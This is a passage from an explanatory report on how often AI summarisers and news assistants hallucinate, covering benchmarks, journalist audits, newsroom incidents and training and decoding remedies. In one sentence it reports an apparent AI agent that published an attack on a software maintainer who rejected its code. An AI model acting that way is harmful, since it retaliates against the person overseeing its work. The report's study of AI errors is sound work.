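| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% |

Only the DeepSeek and Qwen gaps are large. On about 1,000 articles, the difference between the two Gemini models is roughly five summaries.

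One possible explanation is that the reasoning steps introduce errors, which the model then copies into its summary. Vectara tested this by giving R1's reasoning to V3 and asking V3 to write the summary. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. So the text of R1's reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, but the training that taught R1 to reason may be.

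Vectara's preferred explanation is that R1 "overhelps" by adding correct background. R1 described *Weekly Idol* as a South Korean television show, for example, when the article did not mention the country. To check this, Vectara sampled 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people reviewed both summaries of each article:

| | Summaries with a hallucination | Benign | Not benign |
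|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

The two models had almost the same number of harmful errors, and nearly all of the difference between them came from benign additions. But the sample contains only summaries on which HHEM separated the models, so it can't show how often either model makes harmful errors in general.

A benign addition can still matter in news. In one of Vectara's examples, an article reported that police had found "plants" in a grow house and arrested a man. R1's summary called the plants cannabis. Vectara says this was correct, but an editor would have to confirm it before publishing a story about someone under arrest.

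Vectara also used these summaries to argue that HHEM is better than a judge model. HHEM agreed with the reviewers on 88% of R1's summaries, compared with 14% for a simple judge. But 46 of those 50 summaries contained a hallucination, so a detector that flagged every summary would have agreed on 92%. On V3's summaries, HHEM's lead was much smaller, 70% to 63%. The judge's 14% mainly shows that it didn't flag true statements that were missing from the source, which is an error only if a summary must contain nothing beyond its source.

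Reasoning models do better in other tests. Tamber and colleagues ranked 12 models with FaithJudge, and a reasoning model, an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first with a hallucination rate of 7.6%. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) compared o1, o3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 on eight datasets. GPT-5 had the highest average faithfulness on two automatic checks, SummaC and AlignScore, but these models differ in much more than reasoning. Yuan and Zhang also ran a cleaner test by varying how much a single model reasoned. They found that more reasoning did not reliably help and could make summaries less faithful.

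The effect may also depend on the task and the size of the model. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that small reasoning models made more severe faithfulness errors, and made more of them in their reasoning than in their answers. A correct answer sometimes followed unfaithful reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that reasoning models can hallucinate more than other models on simple tasks, though they do better on complex ones.

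The evidence suggests that overhelping is the more likely explanation for R1's rate. We don't know whether it also explains Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, because Vectara's launch article doesn't separate benign additions from other errors. A newsroom considering such a model could read 50 of its flagged summaries and count the two kinds separately. If most flags are for true background, a stricter prompt may fix the problem.

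### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding measures something similar with longer answers and several judges. Each example contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, and the model has to write a detailed answer based only on the document. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the original test has 1,719 examples, 859 of them private. The examples cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail.

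The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using models from three companies reduces the risk that one judge favours its own maker's answers. The judges first decide whether an answer is eligible, meaning it properly addresses the request, and then whether the document supports it. A model therefore can't raise its score with evasive answers, whereas Vectara's leaderboard leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate.

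Soon after the launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. In December 2025 the test became one of four in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025). Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists Grounding scores from the leaderboard's launch of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The lower scores don't show that newer models are worse unless the examples and judges stayed the same.

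The overall FACTS Score is less useful for judging summaries, because it averages Grounding with tests of memory, web search and image description. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, but GPT-5 did slightly better on Grounding.

Gemini 3 Pro failed about 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding and 13.6% of the time on Vectara's leaderboard. The two benchmarks use different documents, judges and pass rules, and a difference in response length alone could produce a gap of that size. If 2% of a model's claims were wrong, an error would appear in 13% of its responses with 7 claims and 30% of those with 18.

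## Auditing published news and AI assistants

Leaderboard tests use known source documents, but someone auditing text in use may have only a published article, or a chatbot's answer with a few links. An AI assistant that searches the web also chooses its own sources, so it can repeat a page accurately and still be wrong.

### Search errors and writing errors

Suppose a reader asks an assistant how many firefighters were hurt in the Leeds warehouse fire. The correct number is three, but an early report on Tuesday night said two. The assistant could go wrong in several ways:

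| Answer | What the cited page contains | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Two injured, in the early report | Search: the assistant relied on an outdated page |
| Forty | Three injured, forty staff | Writing: the assistant had the right page and muddled it |
| Two | Nothing about injuries | Unclear: the number could come from another page, from training or from nowhere |
| Three | Nothing about injuries | Citation: the answer is right, but the link doesn't support it |

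The answer based on the early report is faithful to its source but false. Checking it against the cited page alone would therefore miss the error. An auditor needs three steps:

1. Save the answer, its date, its links and a copy of every linked page, because news pages change.
2. Split the answer into claims and establish what was known about each one on that date.
3. Compare every false claim with the page cited for it.

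The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, gives real examples in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Microsoft's Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This was a search error, because the CBC story it accurately cited was from 2023, before Sweden joined in 2024. In May 2025, ChatGPT made a writing error when it named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and a source it cited had the correct information.

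A Perplexity answer gave Vladimir Putin's time as president as 25 years, but he was prime minister for four of those years. The journalist who checked the answer suspected that the assistant had misinterpreted a source's summary of Putin's 25 years in power. If so, the source was accurate, and the assistant introduced the error by changing years in power to years as president.

Links show what an assistant cited, which may differ from what it retrieved. A newsroom that runs its own tool can settle unclear cases by keeping a log of the search results. Outsiders usually have no such log. For a published story without links, they have to check it against the original speech or document, or ask the person quoted.

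### The EBU and BBC study

The largest audit of assistants by journalists is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the BBC led. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages. Every broadcaster used the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some added local ones. A total of 271 journalists rated just over 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The main percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the core questions.

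The journalists looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and *editorialisation*, which means adding a judgement that the cited source doesn't contain. For each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant issue with quotations, where the answer had any |
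|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 12% |

Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of the answers, and the four assistants differed little, ranging from 18% to 22%.

The 45% in the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), is the share of answers with a significant problem on any criterion. A reader could easily mistake it for a hallucination rate, but it could include correct answers that had no links or left out important background. Context was a significant problem in 14% of answers, and confusing opinion with fact in 6%.

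Gemini also raised the overall figure considerably. Without it, the figure would be about 34%. Gemini linked to no specific page in 42% of its answers.

Even the 20% figure for accuracy isn't a hallucination rate. It includes answers that faithfully repeated an outdated page, such as Copilot's answer on NATO, and excludes invented details too small to mislead anyone. True details missing from the cited page belong under sourcing instead. Measuring the hallucination rate would require comparing every claim in these answers with the pages the assistant used.

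The wording of the questions may have added to the sourcing problems. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", which few ordinary users would write. Gemini made wrong or unverifiable sourcing claims in 54% of its answers, often by naming the broadcaster from the prompt without linking to it. When CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini falsely attributed several statements to CBC News, and none of its five links went there. The EBU suspects that Gemini was following the instruction only in its wording.

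Other features of the study probably made the assistants look better. The broadcasters had to agree on the questions well in advance, so few concerned stories that were still developing. Assistants do worse on such stories. Even weeks after the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of the answers about its death toll had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. Project teams also rechecked the significant issues the journalists had reported, which would remove false alarms but wouldn't find errors the journalists had missed.

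The BBC had run a smaller study on assistants' answers from December 2024. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. But the first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, with different questions and partly different versions of the products. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

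### Questions about the day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a Stanford-led team (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could find precise details in stories published the same day. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from the stories of each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Six chatbots with web search answered all 2,100 questions by choosing from five options. One question was which city hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia.

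Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% of its answers correct, just ahead of Grok 4 on 95.0%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

Answer options make a question easier, because a model can select an answer it couldn't have produced or rule out the others. On 6 April the researchers ran another day's questions with and without the options. Without them, accuracy across the models fell from 86.9% to about 70% or 71%, depending on which of three judge models graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 11 percentage points, Grok 4 about 13 and GPT-4o mini 22. The paper writes these losses with a per cent sign, but they are percentage-point differences. Gemini 3 Pro's loss may be understated, because its results for that day left out Hindi, the language in which every model had done worst in February.

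Turning off search lowered the models' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points on the questions from the American and Canadian service. They still answered 51% to 61% correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, partly because many questions were about people and disputes covered in their training data.

Three judge models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors |
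|---|---|
| The chatbot found no relevant page, or too little | 38.8% |
| It found a page on the topic that gave different details | 32.7% |
| It had the information but gave an answer that the program couldn't score | 9.2% |
| It preferred its own reasoning to the evidence | 8.2% |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| It misread the right page | 3.3% |
| It confused dates or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 3.3% |

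Failures to retrieve the right page therefore account for 71.5% of the errors. In a typical case, a BBC Hindi story reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots found English reports that gave 10% to 12% and answered from those. The answers were faithful to the English reports, which may be right for a different year or definition. They were wrong only because the question asked for the figure in the Hindi report.

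This also helps explain the low score on Hindi questions, 79% compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. The chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering these questions. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the searches towards English pages. BBC Hindi also runs more local stories, and the chatbots did worse on local stories in every language.

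The 71.5% figure calls for some caution. All three judges agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors, and for 9.4% each chose a different one. "Retrieval" also covers some of the model's own work, because the model writes the search query and chooses among the results. Above all, multiple choice hides most writing errors, because a chatbot that only picks an option cannot invent a name. The share of writing errors would probably be higher in full articles or answers.

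The researchers also tested questions that contained a mistake. For each of four models, they took about 100 questions from the American and Canadian service and altered one fact in each. One news story described the nine people who had died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one of the answer options described the people who had died. The correct answer was "Insufficient information to answer", which the researchers had added as a sixth option.

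| Model | Right answer despite the false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same four models scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions. Guessing among six options would score about 17%, so GPT-5 did little better than chance on the altered ones.

The two columns rank the models differently because Claude often noticed the mistake and then chose a wrong option anyway. In a written answer it might have warned the reader, so its 46% may overstate the harm. Suzgun and colleagues wrote the false premises on purpose, so they treat the results as a test of the models' limits, not an estimate of how often users would be misled. But a reporter who half remembers a story can easily put a false premise in a question, and would do better to ask what happened than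 to ask for details of an event that may not have happened.

### Why the two studies give such different figures

The EBU found a significant issue in 45% of answers, while the chatbots in the Stanford-led study got only 12% of the multiple-choice questions wrong. The difference says little about whether assistants improved between 2025 and 2026, because the studies measured different things:

| | EBU and BBC | Suzgun and colleagues |
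|---|---|---|
| Questions | 30 common questions on major stories, plus local ones | 2,100 questions on details in same-day BBC stories |
| Answers | Full text, as a user would see it | One of five options, with a one-day test of free answers |
| Products | Free consumer versions | Models with web search, reached by a program |
| Marking | Journalists, on five criteria | Automatic comparison with the answer in the BBC story |
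| What counts as a failure | Any problem that could mislead a reader | Any wrong answer |

The order reverses if the comparison is limited to accuracy in written answers. The EBU's journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, while about 29% of the free-form answers in the Stanford-led test were wrong. That doesn't mean the newer models were worse either, because the Stanford-led test asked for obscure details and accepted only one answer to each question, whereas the EBU's questions were broad and its journalists could disregard small errors.

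The EBU's design is better for finding problems in the text people read, including altered quotations and missing context. But its ratings don't record whether search or writing caused a problem, and a single answer could take a journalist several hours to rate. The automatic design can cover thousands of questions on the day a story breaks and compare languages on equal terms. A newsroom choosing an assistant could borrow from both by asking for full answers about its own recent stories, marking the claims by hand and noting what each cited page contained.

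Neither study supports using links to judge whether an answer is accurate. The Stanford-led team found no significant relation between how often a model cited sources and how often it was right. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy.

### Repeating the question and counting the claims

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested whether an assistant gives the same answer every day, which both studies left out. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots daily for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

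The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated policies as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations. A few answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

A single test can easily miss an occasional error. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, an auditor who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing a correct answer. An auditor who asks every day for 70 days would expect to see seven wrong answers. Anyone who checks an assistant before adopting it should therefore ask the important questions on several different days.

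In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) count errors by claim as well as by answer. They gave 3,135 political and news prompts to four models, using the versions current on 10 May 2026 with web search available. A judge model, also with web search, then checked each claim in the roughly 12,500 answers.

| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
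| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Claude had the highest error rate per claim, but Grok had the largest share of answers with an error because its answers contained more claims. Claude's errors must also have clustered somewhat within answers, because independent errors at a rate of 4.3% over 17 claims would have affected about 53% of its answers, rather than the 41% observed.

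These rates measure false claims rather than hallucination, because the judge accepted any true claim even if no cited page contained it. Wilde and colleagues scored source quality separately. Claude scored highest on it despite its errors, and GPT-5.5 came third.

The judge is a weak point in the audit. Fact-checking specialists who labelled the test claims agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.39, often because they differed over how strictly to read phrases such as "most states". The judge's results against the final labels imply that it wrongly rejected roughly a quarter of the true claims in the test set. In the main run it rejected fewer than 5% of all claims, so its error rate on true claims must have been lower there and the test claims must have been unusually hard. The test therefore can't be used to correct the rates in the table. GPT-5.5's lead looks too large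 to be explained by judging errors, but the order of the other three is less certain.

### How errors reached readers

Audits estimate how often errors occur under chosen conditions, while individual cases show how a particular error went unnoticed. An error is easiest to trace when the model's input is known.

Apple's notification summaries condensed several alerts into a line or two on an iPhone's screen. In December 2024, a summary under the BBC's name falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. In January 2025, another named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts championship before he had played the final, and a third stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the BBC's story was about a different player. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps later that month.

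The BBC's alerts were correct and the feature did no searching, so the errors arose when it wrote the summaries. No journalist saw the summaries before readers did, and the BBC could only complain afterwards. Littler went on to win the final, so an auditor who checked the claim that he had won a day later would have marked it correct. Auditors therefore have to judge claims by what was known when they appeared.

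A tool that rewrites finished stories, such as the one at the American newspaper publisher McClatchy, also has a known source, so someone inside the company can compare the rewritten story with the reporter's original. An error in both versions came from the reporting, and an error only in the new version came from the tool or from later editing. A reader who sees only the new version can't tell where an error came from.

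In two other cases, a reporter handled the AI tool's output before it reached readers. On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a software library. He had rejected code from an apparent AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The story quoted him as writing that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that this sentence was not in his blog, and that Shambaugh added a note there saying the quotations were not his.

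Benj Edwards, one of the two reporters, took responsibility. He had been adding material from the blog to an existing draft. In a statement reproduced in *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, he said he had tried an experimental tool to extract passages word for word. He told readers that he was ill and in a hurry, and that he ended up presenting ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog as Shambaugh's own words. The site retracted the story, and TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that he lost his job.

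The *New York Times* made a similar mistake with Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. A remark the article attributed to him was an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had "rendered as a quotation", according to the editors' note that Willison (2026) quoted in May. The reporter did not check the tool's output. The corrected article quotes a speech Poilievre gave in April, in which he did not use the word "turncoats" for politicians who had changed allegiance.

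In the *Times* case the tool added the quotation marks, while at Ars Technica the reporter mistook a paraphrase for a quotation. Both errors turned a reasonable summary into a false statement about what someone said. An entailment checker might well miss this kind of error, because the source can support the meaning of a sentence that the speaker never said. Searching the blog or the speech for the exact words would have shown before publication that both quotations were false.

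Assistants alter quotations in the same way. The EBU's journalists found that Perplexity had changed a trade union leader's remark that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" into a statement that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The general meaning is the same, but the union leader didn't use those words.

These cases don't show how often such errors occur, because they came to light through a complaint or a publisher's correction. Shambaugh knew what he had written, but an invented quotation attributed to someone who never sees the article may go uncorrected for years. A publisher that corrects its mistakes openly will also seem less reliable than one that doesn't. Ars Technica reported in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that it had reviewed recent work and found no other problems, which is useful evidence about one site but not about newsrooms in general.

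Calculating an error rate also requires the number of stories written with AI help, which few publishers disclose. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers which estimated that about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, but that figure does not show how many contained errors. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to check every story in a random sample, including those nobody has complained about. If 300 randomly chosen stories contained no invented quotations, the true rate of stories with them would probably be below 1%, provided the checkers could find the original words.

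## Reducing errors in training and decoding

A newsroom that runs an open model on its own computers can retrain it and change how it picks each token, but users of a commercial assistant usually can't do either. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, if a model invents names because its training summaries contained unsupported ones, changing the decoding procedure won't undo what it learned.

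### Removing unsupported training examples

The most direct way to stop a model learning from unsupported summaries is to remove them from the training data. A program searches the article for each name, date and number in the reference summary. If one is missing, the program deletes either the summary sentence that contains it or the whole example.

*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) compared the two options on five datasets. One was Cochrane, which pairs abstracts of medical reviews with expert-written summaries. Some summaries state that the evidence is current to a certain date, which the abstract doesn't give. Models trained on them learned the phrase and filled in wrong dates.

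The table shows the share of outputs with at least one name, date, number or similar item that is not in the source. All the models are versions of BART. The last column shows results for loss truncation, which the next part explains.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Sentences removed | Examples removed | Loss truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1% | 32.0% | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| XSum | 76.9% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 72.6% |
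| Cochrane | 69.3% | 42.1% | 37.1% | 42.7% |
| MedEasi (simplified medical text) | 35.7% | 7.0% | 9.7% | 4.6% |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0% | 12.8% | 22.3% | 14.2% |

Removing sentences more than halved the rate on CNN/DailyMail, while removing whole examples hardly changed it. Shorter references may partly explain the drop, because a model that learns to write less has fewer chances to include an unsupported name. The score on QuestEval, a question-based check, didn't improve on CNN/DailyMail (0.592 before cleaning, 0.591 after). The measure in the table also uses nearly the same rule as the filter, so it can't detect errors the filter misses, such as "forty".

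A simpler explanation for the filter's small effect on XSum may be that Flores and Cohan started from a version of BART that had already learned from the full, uncleaned dataset.

Filtering can also discard a lot of data. Removing whole examples left only 245 of Cochrane's 3,568. On XSum, the same rule kept 54%. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) filtered by automatic consistency scores and kept 58%, while *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) used a stricter rule about names and kept 31%.

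Clean data can make other remedies work better. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) gives PEGASUS a mechanism for copying names from the source. The modified model outscored ordinary PEGASUS by 0.66 points on the original XSum and by 7.98 points on a filtered version. In one example, ordinary PEGASUS added "Ivan Watson" to a summary of an article that didn't mention him. Watson is a CNN correspondent whose name had appeared with Yemen in other training articles. The models with the copying mechanism left him out.

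### Loss truncation

*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) uses the model's own loss to identify bad training examples. The loss of an example, −log *P*(*y* | *x*), is high when the model assigns a low probability to the reference *y* given the article *x*, which may happen when the reference contains a fact that the article lacks.

They tested this idea on Gigaword, a dataset that pairs news articles with their headlines. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article. One headline about a Microsoft product, for instance, added "Thursday". The average loss was 34.3 for these headlines and 20.5 for those that the article fully supported.

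The method has three steps:

1. Train on all the data first. Early losses carry little information, and even a faulty headline can teach the model to write fluently.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and find the cutoff *q* that separates the highest share *c* from the rest.
3. Continue training, but ignore every example above the cutoff:

$$L=\begin{cases}-\log P(y\mid x) & \text{if this is below } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

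A headline with a loss of 34 would have no effect on the model if the cutoff were 30. Kang and Hashimoto set *c* to 0.6 on Gigaword, so they ignored more than half the examples.

Crowd workers gave headlines from a system trained with loss truncation an average factual accuracy score of 3.79, compared with 3.51 for beam search with an ordinarily trained model and 3.63 for human headlines. However, the system that scored 3.79 also picked its headlines from the most probable tenth of its own outputs, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of loss truncation.

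Loss is a weaker sign of unsupported content on other datasets. After one pass through XSum, Flores and Cohan measured an average loss of 0.049 for examples with unsupported items and 0.043 for the rest. The unsupported names were easier to predict than the supported ones, with losses of 0.95 and 1.35. This may be because many of the unsupported names are familiar background, such as "Jean-Claude" before "Juncker". Loss truncation removes details that the model predicts poorly, so the stereotyped additions it is most likely to produce can stay in the data.

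Flores and Cohan also tried a version that adds up the loss only for names, dates and numbers. Compared with ordinary loss truncation, it reduced the rate of unsupported items on Cochrane from 42.7% to 20.6%, but did slightly worse on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The ROUGE score on Cochrane also fell from 37.6 to 21.8, which suggests the summaries lost useful content.

### Training on corrupted summaries

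Filtering gives the model fewer bad examples but doesn't teach it to tell a right name from a wrong one. *Contrastive training* does, using pairs of summaries that differ in one detail. For example, a program could take the summary "A fire in Leeds injured three firefighters" and replace "three" with "forty", another number in the warehouse source.

Chen and colleagues built the model that corrects BART's summaries in this way. They selected XSum examples whose names and numbers all appeared in the article, then swapped these for others of the same type from the same article. A classifier learned to score the original, $\hat y_+$, above the corrupted version, $\hat y_-$. Part of its loss was

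$$L_{rank}=\max(0,\;\hat y_- - \hat y_+ + \gamma)$$

With a margin γ of 0.2, scores of 0.7 for "three" and 0.6 for "forty" give a loss of 0.1. The loss is zero when the score for "three" is at least 0.2 higher than the score for "forty".

The classifier then chose among versions of each new summary that differed in their names and numbers. In the 95 changed summaries that annotators checked, extrinsic errors fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but intrinsic errors rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. Many of the new errors occurred because the article didn't contain the right detail. For example, Helmut Kohl's age at death changed from the correct 87 to 39, a number from the article. Such an error is harder for an editor to catch, because the number appears in the source.

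*Preference training* can use the same pairs to change the summariser itself, by raising the probability of the faithful summary relative to the corrupted one. The model learns mainly to avoid the kinds of error in the pairs, so pairs made only by swapping names do little to prevent invented quotations.

### Rewarding faithfulness

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can discourage guessing if the score penalises unsupported details rather than rewarding guesses that happen to be right.

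The simplest reward is a score that compares the named entities in a summary with those in its source. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reports that Katwe and colleagues trained BART with one such score, the Entity Hallucination Index. Like entity precision, a reward that checks only whether names occur in the source misses names attached to the wrong events.

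Rewarding a summary only for being useful can also lead a model to invent details. *MaxIM* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this. Suppose a summary can be 100 tokens long but needs only 20 to answer the questions used for scoring. The other 80 tokens don't affect the reward. Training also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so it tends to fill them with fluent, plausible text, whether or not the source supports it.

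A reward for accuracy alone has the opposite problem, because a model can avoid errors by writing almost nothing. *SUMONE* (2026), which trains a summariser to condense an AI agent's history, balances these goals. It hides parts of the history, has them reconstructed from the summary, and uses a judge model to compare the result with the original:

$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i+p_i)-\lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{max}}$$

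Here Ω is the set of hidden parts, the precision $p_i$ is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports, and the recall $r_i$ is the share of the original that the reconstruction recovers. The last term penalises length. With λ = 0.5, a short summary with a precision of 0.9, a recall of 0.4 and 40% of the maximum length scores 1.10. One with a precision of 0.85, a recall of 0.7 and 60% of the maximum length scores 1.25. For news, an engineer might give precision more weight, because a missing detail usually does less harm than a false one.

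*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* found that rewarding reasoning models only for the final answer led to more unsupported steps behind correct answers. When the researchers also rewarded faithful steps, small reasoning models did better on questions about a supplied text. The paper does not establish that the method works for long-form writing, and part of its evaluation relied on a judge model.

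### Search, sampling and repetition

Changing the decoding procedure is cheaper than retraining. Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, measured the effect on accuracy. Their models continued the opening lines of 1,000 popular Wikipedia articles, and an automatic fact-checker compared the first five sentences of each continuation with Wikipedia. These are the results for a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

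| Decoding | Different four-token sequences | Supported sentences | Supported sentences, counting repeats once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the two likeliest tokens | 143.5 | 13.0% | 11.1% |
| Beam search | 59.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% |
| Beam search with repeated 20-token phrases blocked | 92.0 | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Delayed beam search | 112.1 | 17.5% | 12.7% |

Beam search produced about twice as many supported sentences as sampling, but most of that lead came from repeating sentences. Among distinct sentences on which the fact-checker could reach a verdict, beam search was still more accurate, with 82% supported compared with 69% for sampling.

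*Delayed beam search* samples the first token of each sentence and uses beam search for the rest. The random start leads to new sentences, while beam search avoids random choices in the middle of a name.

The automatic fact-checker missed many claims, so Massarelli and colleagues also used human annotators. The annotators found support for 65% of the checkable sentences from beam search, 50% from delayed beam search and 41% from sampling. The automatic results ranked the three methods in the same order.

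Engineers often prevent loops with a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the probability of any token that has already appeared. This can also make a correct name less likely. Suppose a report has already mentioned Leeds and should name it again, and "Leeds" has a probability of 0.55 and "Bradford" 0.30. A penalty that halves the probability of used tokens reduces "Leeds" to 0.275, so "Bradford" becomes the most likely choice. Some software also counts the tokens in the prompt, so if the prompt mentions Leeds, the penalty applies even to the first "Leeds" in the output.

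Blocking repeated phrases causes similar trouble if the phrases are short. If "Amira Nazari" takes three tokens, a ban on repeating three-token phrases lets the full name appear only once. Massarelli and colleagues tried phrase lengths from 3 to 20 tokens and found that blocking short phrases made the text less verifiable, because the model had to use less likely words. They didn't measure errors in names separately. Blocking 20-token phrases worked best, but beam search still often produced repetitions with a few words changed. Annotators marked 32% of its sentences as repetitions, compared with 39% without blocking. For news, it is safer to block long phrases or whole sentences and exempt names.

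### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, also reduce randomness later in the sentence, but they do so gradually. Almost anything can follow the start of a sentence, they argue, but few words can correctly complete "Samuel Witwer's father is a". Ordinary nucleus sampling uses the same threshold throughout. *Factual-nucleus sampling* lowers it with each token:

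$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\;p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

*p* is the starting threshold, λ is the rate of decline, and ω is the lowest value allowed. With *p* and λ both at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the threshold is 0.90 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. It stays at 0.30 from the twelfth token and returns to 0.90 at the next sentence. If "Leeds" has a probability of 0.60 and "Bradford" 0.25, a threshold of 0.90 allows both, but one of 0.59 allows only "Leeds".

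Lee and colleagues measured the share of named entities in the output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, which is one minus entity precision. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the results were:

| Decoding | Entities not in the article | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always taking the likeliest token | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.2% |
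| Factual-nucleus sampling, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 7.1% |
| Factual-nucleus sampling, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 1.2% |

The entity measure agreed well with one expert's fact-checking (correlation of −0.77) but less well with a majority vote that included two crowd workers (−0.46).

These models wrote without a source. When a model summarizes a source, lower randomness helps if the model already gives the right word the highest probability, but not if the source doesn't contain that word. For example, if the source doesn't name the fire chief, a low sampling threshold makes the model choose "John" more often after "fire chief".

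Lee and colleagues got a larger improvement by combining this method with extra training. Ordinary training on Wikipedia did not help, but putting the article's title in front of every sentence did, probably because the model could then tell who "he" or "she" was. They also trained the model to predict only the second half of each sentence. In a model with 530 billion parameters, the full combination reduced the share of entities that did not appear in the article from 33.3% to 14.5%, though the text became much less varied.

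### Context-aware decoding

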